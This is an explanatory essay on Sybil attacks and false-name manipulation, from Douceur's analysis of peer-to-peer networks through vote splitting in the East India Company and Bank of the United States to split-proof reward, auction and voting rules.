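# Sybil attacks: why limits on each identity fail when identities are cheap, and what can replace them

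## What a Sybil attack is and why a network cannot see it

In a Sybil attack, one party joins a computer network, or any other system that counts participants, under many identities and so gains the influence of many participants. For example, the members of a peer-to-peer storage network keep files for one another on their own machines, with no central server. Each machine appears to the others as a node. Suppose a user saves her file on five nodes. If each node had an independent one-in-ten chance of losing the file, all five copies would be lost only once in 100,000 cases. But if one attacker runs all five nodes, her file's survival depends on him alone. She cannot tell this from the replies she gets, because the attacker can answer correctly under every identity until he decides to stop.

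An entity is a party that makes its own decisions, such as a person, a firm, or a group under one control. An identity is what the system counts as one participant, such as an account, a cryptographic key or a node's identifier. Sybil identities are several identities that one entity controls and presents as independent. Digital signatures do not expose them. A signature shows that a message comes from the holder of a particular key, which stops anyone else from writing under that identity, but it does not show how many other keys that holder has.

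The name dates from 2002, when John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* gave the problem its standard analysis. Brian Zill, his colleague at Microsoft Research, suggested the name, taking it from Flora Rheta Schreiber's book *Sybil* (1973), the case study of a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. An older term from the Cypherpunks mailing list, "pseudospoofing", did not catch on.

### Douceur's model

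Douceur's model assumes conditions that favor the defender. Every entity connects to a shared communication cloud that delivers its messages to all the others within a bounded time, and nobody can flood the network. Correct entities follow the rules and present one identity each. Faulty entities may do anything their resources allow, except break standard encryption. One correct machine, the "local entity", has to decide which identities to accept, and ideally it would accept all the legitimate ones and none of the counterfeits. An attack that works under these conditions should also work on the real internet, where conditions are worse, so the favorable assumptions strengthen the negative result. However, the model excludes direct cables between machines, because a cable already shows that a distinct device is at the other end.

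Without a trusted agency, the local entity can learn about strangers only by testing them itself or by relying on other participants to vouch for them. Douceur proves two lemmas about each method and calls the proofs nearly trivial.

### Testing identities directly

Two identities can convince a stranger that they belong to different entities only by performing a task that a single entity could not. The task has to use up something scarce. The local entity might accept only replies that arrive within a short interval, which tests bandwidth. It might ask each identity to store a large block of incompressible data and later demand random excerpts, which tests disk space. Or it might send a random number and ask for data to attach to it so that a hash function (a scrambling function that nobody can run backwards) gives an output ending in, say, twenty zero bits. The solver must use trial and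 error, and each further zero doubles the expected work, but the challenger can check the answer with a single calculation.

Honest machines differ in resources. If the weakest honest member must be able to solve the puzzle, an attacker with ρ times that member's resources can solve it ρ times (Douceur's first lemma). A server with 500 times the power of the weakest laptop counts as 500 participants. Making the puzzle twice as hard halves the number of identities the attacker can create, but it also shuts out the weakest laptops.

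Kimwolf, a botnet of hijacked devices such as streaming boxes, picture frames and routers, shows how large ρ can get. In February 2026 its operators said they had tried to join 700,000 infected devices to I2P, a volunteer-run anonymity network (Krebs on Security, 2026). I2P's founder estimated that the whole network had 15,000 to 20,000 devices on a given day. The operators apparently wanted a backup channel for controlling the botnet and disrupted I2P by accident. A week later, I2P was running at about half its normal capacity. It isn't clear how many of the 700,000 got in, though users saw tens of thousands of new nodes. Each ran on a real device with its own processor and connection, so a resource test that ordinary members could pass would have kept few of them out.

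The timing of the tests matters as much as their difficulty. Suppose the puzzle takes one minute and the local entity tests newcomers as they arrive. An attacker can solve one puzzle after another, each under a different name. One ordinary machine can collect 1,440 identities in a day this way and keep going. Hence, by the second lemma, a single attacker can present any number of identities unless the local entity tests them all simultaneously. Douceur sees no way around this for processor time and bandwidth. Storage is different because the local entity can keep asking for new excerpts and remove any identity that fails. But the test then has to occupy most of each member's disk indefinitely, which leaves little room for useful work unless the test data is itself worth storing.

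Testing all identities at the same time gives only temporary protection if the test is never repeated. In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) restate Douceur's requirement as a deadline that all identities share, and they apply it in every period because systems repeatedly give influence to whichever identities are active at the time. If a registered identity only has to send a signed message to stay active, one laptop core can keep about 80,000 identities active in a two-second window.

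### Taking the word of others

Testing everyone is laborious, so a network might let accepted members vouch for new ones. Suppose a newcomer needs *q* members to vouch for it. Douceur's third lemma gives two ways for a group of attackers to defeat this rule. The group can have *q* or more members, each with one legitimate identity. A smaller group can pass the direct test *q* times if its combined resources match those of *q* minimal machines, plus one more for each attacker to allow for rounding. With *q* = 10, four attackers with the power of fourteen minimal machines can always do this. Their ten identities can then vouch for as many more as the attackers want, without any of the new ones having to pass a test.

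The fourth lemma is more surprising because every voucher is honest. Suppose 10,000 correct machines run their tests without coordinating their timing, and *q* is 100. An attacker with one minimal machine can divide them into 100 groups of 100. He passes the first group's test under one name, the second group's test an hour later under another, and so on. Each name then has 100 honest vouchers that tested it properly, so the local entity accepts all 100 names. In general, the attacker can get as many identities as there are correct entities divided by *q*, rounded down. If each faulty entity can present 100 identities, a system that can survive one third of its identities being faulty can survive only one entity in 300 being faulty.

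To prevent this, all the correct machines would have to test at the same moment, so every honest newcomer would face thousands of challenges at once. A newcomer can't use the same disk space to answer them all, because a bit stored for one challenger is unavailable to another. But it can answer them all with one puzzle solution. Douceur designed his puzzle so that a machine can join the challengers' random numbers into one string and solve the puzzle once for the whole string. Each challenger then checks that the string contains its own number. An attacker could use the same method to answer for several false identities with one piece of work, but a challenger that receives the same string from two supposedly different identities can detect the deception.

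### The conclusion and its limits

Douceur concludes that without a central authority, explicit or implicit, a network can limit Sybil identities only under three conditions. All entities must have nearly the same resources. They must all test every identity at the same time. If they rely on vouching, the required number of vouchers must exceed the number of faulty entities in the network. For large systems, he calls these conditions "neither justifiable as assumptions nor practically realizable". This is a judgement about real networks rather than a theorem, but it is hard to dispute for networks that anyone may join. The Kimwolf episode alone is enough to rule out the assumption of nearly equal resources.

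The authority is sometimes easy to overlook. CFS, a cooperative storage system, derived each node's identifier partly from its internet address, so it relied on ICANN, the organisation that oversees address allocation. Douceur pointed out that a proposed privacy feature of the newer address standard, IPv6, would undo much of that protection, although its designers did not intend to weaken CFS. Anyone who relies on addresses, phone numbers or device keys depends in the same way on whoever issues them.

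Simultaneous direct tests limit an attacker to ρ identities, which some systems can tolerate, so Douceur's argument does not prove that damage is always unlimited. It also does not prove that a central authority will succeed, because he assumes an agency that can vouch for one identity per entity and leaves open how the agency would verify this.

It also does not rule out every useful test of distinctness. Bazzi and Konjevod showed this in *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks* by using the physical locations of machines, which the model leaves out. Suppose two honest machines, A and B, are 3,000 kilometres apart, and one attacker is less than 1,500 kilometres from A. A and B send probes to an identity and time the replies. The attacker can delay a reply to appear farther away, but he cannot make it arrive early, so none of his identities can appear to be within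 1,500 kilometres of B. A user who stores her file with five identities that prove they are near A and five that prove they are near B knows that at least five of the ten copies are on different, honest machines, although she cannot tell which five. Bazzi and Konjevod call this group distinctness, and it is enough to keep a file safe. This simple version fails if the attacker has machines near both A and B. Their fuller protocols tolerate some collusion and some lying measurers, but they still need reply times that track distance reasonably well.

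### How many false identities an attacker needs

Where each identity has equal weight, the size of the task follows from one line of algebra, which Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, use to turn a goal into a number of accounts. With N honest identities and g false ones, the attacker's share of the count is g/(N + g). Setting this equal to the share t that he wants and solving for g gives

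g = t·N / (1 − t),

rounded up to a whole number. For N = 10,000, a third of the count takes 5,000 false identities, and a half takes 10,000 (10,001 for a strict majority). One third matters because many protocols by which computers reach agreement lose their guarantees once a third of the participants are faulty. The number climbs steeply towards the top: nine tenths would take 90,000.

N counts only the honest identities that take part. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 members vote, 500 false voters make up a third of the votes cast. The formula also assumes that the system accepts every false identity. It leaves out their cost, which can be much less than the listed price times g when one phone number or machine serves several accounts.

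An attacker can exploit any rule that depends on a count of identities by creating more of them. If each account gets ten free queries a day, someone with a hundred accounts gets a thousand, and a rate limit per account multiplies in the same way. In a one-account-one-vote poll, the attacker gets one vote for each account. Matching schemes, in which a sponsor adds more money to projects with more separate donors, pay out for donors who do not exist, and sellers can raise their reputation scores by writing their own reviews. Within networks, the attacker can fill committees drawn from the current members, or the list of peers through which a victim reaches everyone else. If a rule gives influence in proportion to computing power, dividing the same power among more identities does not by itself add influence. One can calculate whether a particular rule rewards splitting.

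### Reputation and whitewashing

Reputation systems often fail to stop Sybil attacks, even though false identities start with no reputation. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is proof against these attacks, though some asymmetric ones are, as summarised in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026). A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of who rated whom, regardless of who the raters are. An attacker can therefore build a replica of the whole community out of false identities and put one of his own in the place of its most respected member, and the function must give that identity the same score as the real member. An asymmetric function avoids this by starting from particular participants whom the user already trusts.

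Whitewashing is cruder and needs only one identity at a time. A participant with a bad reputation abandons their identity and registers again with a clean record. Limiting how many accounts a person can hold at once does not prevent this. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) cite a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend for an online support group. When the members found out, she moved to other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and was last heard from claiming to be dying of AIDS.

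One model shows how the ability to discard a name harms everyone else. A large population plays repeatedly in random pairs. If both players cooperate, each gets 1; if both cheat, each gets 0; if only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. In every period a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the record of every name. When names are permanent, full cooperation can be sustained by a simple rule under which players cheat only those who broke the rule last time. When names are free, the rule fails because a player can cheat, collect 2, discard the name, and return under a new one that is trusted as much as any other newcomer's.

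The community's defence is to make beginners "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it, so a player who cheats and starts again always loses more than the cheating gained. This deters cheating but also harms newcomers who have done nothing wrong. If a fraction α of the players turn over each period, the average loss is α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would yield, or about 5% when a tenth turn over and 11% when a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick prove that, for α below 0.3, no other equilibrium does appreciably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Online traders use milder versions. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer at once. *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* reaches a similar result using an evolutionary approach. Players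 who judge others by their record can defeat whitewashers only if they seldom cooperate with strangers, which lowers welfare for all.

An entry fee on each new name would replace the dues, but Friedman and Resnick found that when wealth varies, the best fee often excludes some poorer players and still fails to deter the richest from cheating and paying again. They prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary issues each person a single pseudonym per community, using cryptography that keeps it from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Newcomers who hold one can be trusted from the start, because they cannot replace it with another. The intermediary must be able to recognise anyone who has already applied, which makes it the central authority that Douceur's argument assumes is absent.

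## Voting caps in early corporations and the splitting of shares

Companies faced the same problem long before computer networks, even though they had a central authority. Each company kept a register of its shareholders, the people on it were real, and shares cost money. Many companies limited the votes that one shareholder could cast. Large shareholders evaded the limit by registering some of their shares in the names of nominees. These were friends, relatives or clerks who voted as instructed and later gave the shares back. The company could check that a nominee existed and that the shares were in his name, but the register did not show whose instructions he followed.

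### The East India Company

The East India Company held England's monopoly of trade with Asia, and from 1757 it was also the dominant power in Bengal. Its shareholders met in a General Court, which voted on the dividend and elected 24 directors every April. In 1693 a shareholder had one vote for each £1,000 of stock, up to ten votes, according to *The Government of India*, a digest of the statutes. By the middle of the eighteenth century, anyone with £500 of stock had one vote, even if he had owned it for only an hour, and a larger holding carried no extra votes. A shareholder with £10,000 therefore had one vote, but he could control twenty by transferring the stock to twenty people in lots of £500.

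Proprietors had split their stock now and then since the Company's early days. Lucy Sutherland, the historian who reconstructed the practice, dates its organised use to 1763, when Robert Clive, the general who had won Bengal for the Company, tried to unseat its leading director, Laurence Sulivan. The Company had to pay Clive an income of nearly £30,000 a year, assigned to him by the ruler of Bengal, and hostile directors could stop the payments. Macaulay, who drew on Clive's letters, wrote that Clive spent £100,000 on stock and divided it among people he could depend on. At face value that was enough for 200 votes, but the stock traded above face value, so he probably got fewer. Clive lost, and the directors stopped his income soon after the election.

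Splitting took some organising, because proprietors had to vote in person in London. Bankers raised the money, large proprietors lent their stock, and brokers found people to hold it. Sir Matthew Fetherstonehaugh put as much as £16,500 of stock at Clive's disposal, enough for 33 votes. After the election the nominees sold the stock back at a price fixed in advance. The splitting was no secret. Each side circulated lists of the other's split voters, some of whom received threatening letters or appeared in abusive ballads. A Company by-law barred anyone who created votes by collusive transfers from ever holding office, but it was unlikely to be enforced, because the people responsible for enforcing it were splitting stock themselves.

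In 1767 Parliament required proprietors to hold their stock for six months before voting with it, with exceptions for stock that came by inheritance or marriage. Organisers could no longer split stock to create new voters when a dispute came up suddenly in the General Court. But they knew the date of the April election, so they made their transfers for it by October. About 900 people voted for directors in 1767, and 1,448 did so in 1770.

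Nobody could count the split votes directly, because a nominee looked like any other small proprietor, but the share accounts allow a rough estimate. In 1724 slightly more than a quarter of them held exactly £500, the amount needed for a vote, and by 1773 about half did. Bowen (1991), in *The ‘Little Parliament’*, puts the total in March 1773 at 2,826 accounts, so around 1,400 held exactly £500. Many of these must have belonged to genuine investors who bought just enough to take part. But proprietors had acquired 44% of the £500 holdings, about 620 accounts, in September or October, the last two months that qualified them to vote in April. At the average rate for the other ten months, they would have acquired only about 160 in two months. The difference of some 460 accounts is a crude estimate of the temporary voters in a single year. It may be too high, since genuine buyers who wanted to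 vote also had a reason to buy before the deadline.

The six-month rule made splitting riskier. For half a year the stock legally belonged to somebody else, and the organisers had promised to buy it back at a fixed price, often with borrowed money. If the stock traded at twice its face value, each vote tied up £1,000, and a 10% fall in the price would cost the organiser £100 a vote, or £20,000 on 200 votes. In May 1769 bad news from India brought a fall of more than 10%. A syndicate that included Sulivan had borrowed a large quantity of stock at an inflated price to make votes, and it could not meet its obligations. Ten years later he was still trying to repair the family fortune. Sutherland thought the longer loans had probably made the crash worse. Splitting still continued until 1773, because control of the Company was worth more than the added expense of a false vote.

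Parliament conceded in the Regulating Act of 1773 that the six-month rule had not been enough to prevent collusive transfers. The act raised the qualification from £500 to £1,000 and the holding period from six months to twelve, so a false vote tied up twice as much stock for twice as long. Proprietors also had to swear that the stock was their own. Bowen notes that the act gave larger holders more votes, with two for £3,000 of stock, three for £6,000 and a maximum of four for £10,000. A proprietor with £10,000 could still gain by splitting it, but only from four votes to ten, whereas before the act he could go from one to twenty. Someone with £100,000 still had a large incentive to split, which would raise his votes from four to 100.

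Splitting on the old scale ended after 1773. It's hard to say which change ended it, because the act also made the elections less valuable to win. Directors now served for four years, and only six of the 24 places came up each April, so a single campaign could no longer replace the whole board. About half the accounts held exactly £500, and all of them lost the vote, including those that belonged to honest investors rather than nominees.

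### The Bank of the United States

American lawmakers tried a more gradual limit. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury Secretary, objected to an existing bank's rule of one vote per share because a few large shareholders could monopolise the bank's power and benefits. *The First and Second Banks of the United States* (Holdsworth and Dewey, 1910) describes the compromise in the 1791 charter of the first national bank. One share carried one vote, three shares carried two, five carried three, and so on at a falling rate until 100 shares carried twenty.

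The second national bank, chartered in 1816, had a similar scale. The *Act to incorporate the subscribers to the Bank of the United States* gave a shareholder one vote for the first one or two shares, then another for every two shares up to ten, every four up to thirty, every six up to sixty, every eight up to 100, and every ten above that. No person, partnership or corporation could have more than thirty votes. The third column below shows how many votes the same shares would carry if each were held in a different name.

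| Shares | Votes in one name | Votes with one share per name |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 60 | 15 | 60 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 200 | 30 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 |

The scale gave small holdings more votes per share, so splitting helped even a shareholder well below the cap, as it does under any such scale. Splitting also cost almost nothing. At the East India Company an extra vote required another £500 of stock, but here a single $100 share in another name was enough, and the shareholder was buying the share anyway. Going by the charter's text, he did not always need a nominee. A merchant with 200 shares of his own and 200 in his firm's name could cast thirty votes for each holding.

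The charter gave investors a second reason to use many names. If they applied for more shares than were on offer, the commissioners were to cut the largest subscriptions first, and could not reduce any subscription while a larger one remained. An investor who expected heavy demand could protect his shares by applying for them in small lots under different names. In the first round, investors applied for fewer shares than were on offer, so the commissioners had no need to cut any subscriptions.

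Congress did require that, after the first election, a share carry no vote unless its owner had held it for three months. This rule was aimed at someone who spread his shares around shortly before an election. It did not stop someone who had subscribed under hundreds of names at the outset, because by the second election all of those holdings were old enough. The charter also let shareholders living in the United States vote by proxy, authorising someone else to vote for them. Clive's allies had needed to get every nominee to London on the day of the vote, whereas an American organiser needed only signed authorisations.

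Baltimore investors exploited this. Ralph Catterall's 1903 history of the Bank describes how George Williams, one of its directors, put 1,172 shares into 1,172 names and acted as attorney for all of them. In his own name, the shares would have carried thirty votes. It would have taken about 39 honest shareholders, with at least 200 shares each, to cast 1,172 votes. A committee of the House of Representatives that investigated the Bank reported in January 1819 that the judges at the first two elections had let people cast more than thirty votes by posing as attorneys for others, although the judges knew who owned the shares. Like the officials in London, the judges did not want to apply the rule.

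Control of the Bank mattered because the Bank lent money. Williams and two officers of the Baltimore branch, its president James Buchanan and its cashier James McCulloh, borrowed heavily from the branch to speculate in the Bank's shares. The branch lost well over a million dollars.

### Swearing to ownership

Congress responded with an act of 3 March 1819 that required an oath of ownership. Maryland passed a similar law for its own banks later that year, recorded in the Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1819*. A shareholder who wanted someone else to vote on his behalf had to sign a power of attorney before a witness, swear the oath before a notary, judge or justice of the peace, and file the document with the bank.

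The oath ruled out several evasions. The shareholder swore that he was "truly and in good faith the owner" of the shares listed, which a nominee could not honestly say. He swore that he owned no other shares in the bank, so he could not divide his holding among several documents. He also swore that nobody else had any direct or indirect interest in the shares beyond what the document stated, and that no other authorisation to vote on his behalf was in force. Each authorisation was valid for only one election. The bank's directors, officers and clerks could not act as proxies, which kept management from collecting shareholders' votes.

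Maryland also threatened election judges with a fine of up to $2,000 or up to a year in prison for accepting a proxy vote without the proper oath. Shareholders who lied faced the penalties for perjury. These penalties improved on a holding period because someone in Williams's position would have needed 1,172 people to commit a crime before an official, and any one of them could later have testified against him. Each name he added would have increased his risk but gained him only one more vote.

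But an oath of ownership did not stop shareholders from voting as someone else told them to. A rich man could give shares to his sons or employees, who could then truthfully swear that they owned them and vote as he wished. He would have to give up the dividends and trust them not to sell, so this was a much more expensive way to buy votes than lending shares for an afternoon. It might cost very little, though, for a family that intended to pass on the shares anyway. The oath also depended on someone being willing to prosecute. The East India Company's by-law had threatened a lifetime ban without deterring anyone.

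### *Pender v Lushington*

English judges took a different view of nominees. The Direct United States Cable Company gave its shareholders one vote for every ten shares, up to 100 votes. Apart from rounding, splitting made no difference to anyone with fewer than 1,000 shares, but a holder of 10,000 could raise their votes from 100 to 1,000 by dividing the shares equally among ten names. Before a contested meeting, the telegraph magnate John Pender and his allies spread their shares among nominees to gain votes. Lushington, who chaired the meeting, refused to count the nominees' votes, and Pender's side lost. Pender went to court, and in 1877 Sir George Jessel, the Master of the Rolls, ruled in his favour.

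Jessel relied on the company's articles, its founding rules, which gave votes to members. A member was someone whose name was on the register. The Companies Act of 1862 did not allow a company to enter trusts on its register, so the company had to treat a nominee as the owner of his shares, and the chairman had no right to ask for whom he held them. The reason for the transfer did not matter either, because Jessel treated a vote as part of the shareholder's property, which he could use for his own reasons, even reasons that other shareholders thought harmful to the company. A shareholder whose vote the chairman rejected could therefore sue to have it counted. The court ordered the directors not to act as though the nominees' votes were invalid.

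This seems to defeat the point of the cap, since whoever wrote a limit of 100 votes per member presumably did not mean 100 votes per name. Yet the alternative had serious problems. The rule about trusts spared companies from settling who really owned a share each time they paid a dividend or recorded a sale. And if Lushington had been allowed to look behind the register, a chairman fighting for control could have thrown out his opponents' votes on suspicion and let his friends' nominees through. The Bank's election judges had shown how officials might use such discretion.

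Maryland made each shareholder who voted by proxy state under oath whether anyone else had an interest in his shares, whereas under *Pender* an English chairman could not refuse a registered member's vote on the ground that someone else had such an interest. The limit in the Cable Company's articles was still valid after the case, but it applied to each name on the register, and a large shareholder could use as many names as people would lend him.

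### Why companies capped votes, and why they stopped

Scholars disagree about what the caps were for. Eric Hilt, an economic historian, argues that they protected small investors and so encouraged them to buy shares in companies that one rich man might otherwise run for his own benefit. Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler, legal scholars, argue in *The Evolution of Shareholder Voting Rights* (2014) that the caps protected shareholders mainly as customers. Local merchants paid for the turnpike, canal or bank that their businesses needed. If one of them gained control, he could overcharge the rest or refuse them service, and they often had no competitor to turn to. Sarah Haan treats voting rights as a matter of political economy and focuses more on the power they give large investors.

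The Bank's history fits the customer explanation rather well. Hamilton worried that a small group might take the benefits of a bank for itself, and the main benefit was credit. The Baltimore directors then did roughly that. The Maryland law that introduced the oath also barred directors from borrowing on better terms than anyone else. But small shareholders also lost money when insiders drained a branch, so the episode does not rule out Hilt's explanation.

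The East India Company is harder to fit into Hansmann and Pargendler's account, because most people who drank its tea owned none of its stock. But many of its voters did have business with it. Shipowners hired out vessels to the Company, and men who had served in India wanted posts for their relatives or, in Clive's case, an income. They cared about who controlled the Company's contracts and appointments, which is close to that account, except that these voters were mostly selling to the Company rather than buying from it.

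None of these accounts gives evasion as the main reason caps disappeared. Hansmann and Pargendler attribute the change to other protections for customers. Competition increased, governments took over some roads and waterworks, and regulators limited what the remaining monopolies could charge. A shareholder who could rely on these protections had less need for a cap.

The timing also suggests that evasion alone did not end voting caps. Parliament responded to split votes in 1767 and again in 1773 by tightening the rules, and Congress adopted a graduated scale in 1816, half a century after splitting had become notorious in London. When that scale failed in Baltimore, Congress added an oath and kept the cap. Lawmakers evidently thought the limits were worth repairing. Evasion probably contributed by making caps a burden to enforce, since enforcement involved paperwork, lawsuits and lost votes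 for honest small holders. Once a company's customers had other protection, it had little reason to keep enforcing the cap.

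## How to test whether a rule rewards splitting

A designer can find out whether a limit invites splitting before anyone has tried to evade it. She needs only the formula that turns what an identity holds into its weight. Let f(x) be the weight of an identity that holds x. The holding might be shares, money or computing power, and the weight might be votes, a quota or a claim on a reward. Splitting never pays if, for all holdings x and y,

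f(x + y) ≥ f(x) + f(y).

The left side of the inequality is what an entity gets by keeping everything under one identity, and the right side is what it gets by dividing everything between two. Testing two identities is enough, because an entity can reach ten by splitting off one at a time. If any pair of numbers breaks the inequality, the rule rewards splitting.

If the reverse inequality holds, f(x + y) ≤ f(x) + f(y), merging never increases total weight. This property matters too, because a rule that rewards merging encourages small holders to put their holdings under one name, which gives control to whoever runs that name. The table shows the total weight of someone with 100 units under five rules.

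| Rule | One identity with 100 | Four identities with 25 each | 100 identities with 1 each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flat vote, f(x) = 1 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| Cap, f(x) = min(x, 25) | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Square root, f(x) = √x | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Proportional, f(x) = x | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Convex, f(x) = x²/100 | 100 | 25 | 1 |

The flat vote, the cap and the square root all fail the split test. The cap fails only for people with more than 25 units, since below that it is the same as the proportional rule. The square root, which is the basis of quadratic voting, fails at every size because dividing a holding equally among n identities multiplies its weight by √n. The convex rule passes, but four people with 25 units each could quadruple their combined weight by merging. A minimum holding also rewards merging. If identities with fewer than 50 units get nothing and the rest get proportional weight,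 splitting never helps, but two people with 30 units each get no weight unless they merge.

Only the proportional rule passes both tests. If both inequalities hold, then f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), so three units must get three times the weight of one unit, half a unit must get half, and the same goes for every fraction. Since weights are never negative, adding to a holding cannot reduce its weight. A holding that is not an exact fraction must therefore get a weight between those of any smaller fraction and any larger one. Those fractions can be arbitrarily close to the holding, which leaves only f(x) = a·x, where a is a constant.

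A rule that passes the split test cannot give small holders any real advantage. If someone with 100 units gets less than 100 times the weight of someone with one unit, she can get exactly 100 times as much by splitting into 100 identities. A split-proof rule must therefore give her at least as much weight per unit as the small holder gets. Rounding can produce exceptions, since with one vote for every ten full shares a holder of 19 gets no more than a holder of ten, but these do not amount to a policy of favoring small holders. A designer who does not know who controls which identities can resist splitting or favor small holders, but not both, although early corporations tried to do both with voting caps.

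### Dividing a fixed reward

So far, the weight of an identity has depended only on its own holding. Letting it depend on everyone's holdings might allow more rules that don't reward splitting. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) studies this possibility for Bitcoin. Bitcoin's miners are computers that compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error, much like the one Douceur described. The first to solve it adds the next block of transactions to the shared ledger and collects a reward. A miner with 3% of the computing power wins about 3% of the time, so its average reward is proportional to its power.

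Chen and colleagues considered every rule that takes a list of the miners' computing power and returns each miner's average reward. They imposed four conditions: the rule ignores the miners' names, it pays out the whole reward, no miner can gain by splitting, and no group can merge and share the proceeds according to what each member contributed in a way that leaves every member better off. If miners care only about their average reward, the proportional rule is the only one that meets all four.

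To see why, suppose one miner has three units of power and two others have one unit each. If the large miner split into three, there would be five identical identities, and each would have to get a fifth of the reward. The large miner can therefore get three fifths by splitting, so the rule must give it at least that much when it doesn't split. But if the rule gave it more than three fifths, three miners with one unit each would gain by merging into a miner of that size. The large miner must therefore get exactly three fifths, and the other two share the rest equally. Repeating the argument for one large miner at a time covers any list of miners.

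Reward rules based on squares and square roots each break one of the conditions. Suppose one miner has two units of power and two others have one each. If rewards are proportional to the square of each miner's power, the large miner gets two thirds of the total and would get only half by splitting into two equal identities. But the two small miners, who together get a third, could get half by merging. If rewards are proportional to the square root, the large miner gets about 41% and could get half by splitting the same way.

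Letting the system keep part of the reward does not help small miners much. If no group of miners can merge so that some members gain and none lose, the system must still divide what it pays out in proportion to computing power. The fraction paid out can depend on the total computing power, but it can't fall as the total rises, or a miner might gain by switching machines off. In *Bitcoin*, Leshno and Strack (2020) derive the same reward scheme from the slightly different conditions that miners are anonymous and that none has an incentive to consolidate or to assume several identities.

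Both results change once miners dislike risk. Bitcoin pays the whole reward to one winner, and a small miner might wait twenty years for its first reward. Suppose two miners each win 1% of the time. If they merged and shared rewards equally, each would get half as much twice as often, so its income would be steadier with the same average. A rule could discourage merging by giving the merged miner less than a 2% chance of winning, but then any miner of that size would gain by splitting in two. Chen and colleagues prove that no lottery that pays the whole reward to a single miner can remove both incentives, except one that never pays anybody. In practice, most Bitcoin miners join pools that share rewards, and in September 2019 the largest pool had about 20% of the computing power.

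The remedy is to divide every reward in proportion to each miner's estimated power, instead of leaving payment to chance. The system can estimate that power by asking miners for many solutions to an easier puzzle. It can still choose at random who adds the next block. Miners then have no reason to merge for a steadier income, though small miners still get no more per unit of power than large ones.

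A lottery that replaces votes still needs the split test. If each identity gets one ticket, an entity with 100 identities gets 100 tickets, just as it would get 100 votes. If tickets are proportional to holdings, splitting the holdings among more identities doesn't change the entity's total.

### False names in auctions

An auction has no formula for the weight of an identity, because what each bidder wins and pays depends on the other bids. A bidder can still gain by bidding under several names. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call an auction false-name-proof if every bidder does best by bidding their true values under one name, whatever the others do.

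The standard design for auctions that sell several goods at once and let people bid on bundles is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. It allocates the goods to maximize the total value of the winning bids, and each winner pays the loss that their presence causes the other bidders. If everyone bids under only one name, nobody can do better than by bidding honestly.

Suppose Alice values each of two goods at £7, so the pair is worth £14 to her. Bob wants only the pair and values it at £12. If Alice bids honestly, she wins both goods and pays £12, because that is what Bob would have gained without her.

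Now suppose Alice registers as two bidders, A and B, each of whom bids £7 for a different good. Both win. Without A, Bob would have won, and the other bidders' winning bids would have totalled £12. With A present, they total £7, all from B. A pays the difference, £5, and by the same calculation so does B. Alice gets both goods for £10 instead of £12.

Alice can do better still by bidding more than the goods are worth to her. If A and B each bid £12, the other bidders' winning bids total £12 with or without A, so A pays nothing. The same is true of B, so Alice gets both goods for free. This would work even if she valued them at only £1 each, and she would then get them instead of someone who valued them six times as much.

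A different way of setting prices would not solve the problem. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof auction of this kind can always give the goods to the people who value them most. To illustrate their proof with small numbers, suppose Alice wants only the first good, Carol wants only the second, each values hers at £7, and Bob still values the pair at £12. Alice and Carol should win. Alice would also win if she valued her good at just over £5, and she could then be charged no more than that. So she must still pay no more than about £5 when she values it at £7, or she would pretend to value it less. The same applies to Carol.

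When Alice wants both goods and Carol is absent, Alice can bid under two names to reproduce the previous situation and pay about £10 at most. A false-name-proof auction must therefore charge her no more than that under one name. But if she values each good at £5.50, the pair is worth £11 to her and £12 to Bob, so Bob should win. Alice can claim to value them at £7 each, win both for about £10, and make a profit of about £1. She gains by lying, so the auction isn't false-name-proof.

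These examples go wrong because Bob wants the goods only as a pair. A's bid can beat his only when B also bids, so each false name makes the other more useful. Yokoo and colleagues show that VCG is safe if additional bidders never add more to the total value when more bidders are already present. For example, it is safe to sell identical goods this way if nobody values a second unit more than the first. The condition must hold for the bids as well as the true values, so the auctioneer has to refuse bids that violate it.

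Where bidders do want bundles, a seller can give up some efficiency to protect against splitting. One option is to sell all the goods as a single lot, which leaves nothing to split. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes a more flexible protocol. In simulations, it produced more value than selling a single lot, but it does not guarantee that the goods go to the people who value them most.

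### Votes that cannot count

The same requirement is much more damaging in elections. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by casting extra votes, and it satisfies participation if nobody gains by not voting. Together, these conditions prevent a rule from taking into account how many votes each option receives.

Suppose 100 people vote for A and one votes for B. If another vote for A raised A's chance of winning, a supporter of A would gain by casting it under a false name. If it lowered A's chance, an honest supporter with only that vote would do better to stay at home. If a rule must neither reward false names nor penalize voting, the extra vote can make no difference. Votes for A can therefore be removed one at a time, until one remains, without changing the result. With one vote each, a rule that treats the two options alike has to toss a coin, so it must also toss a coin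 when the vote is 100 to one. This argument follows a lemma in Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*. The paper concludes that no rule that always picks a definite winner can meet both requirements and treat all options alike, even if extra ballots must be copies of the voter's honest one.

A few voting rules that use chance don't reward splitting. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* describes all the ones that treat options alike. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if the voters disagree.

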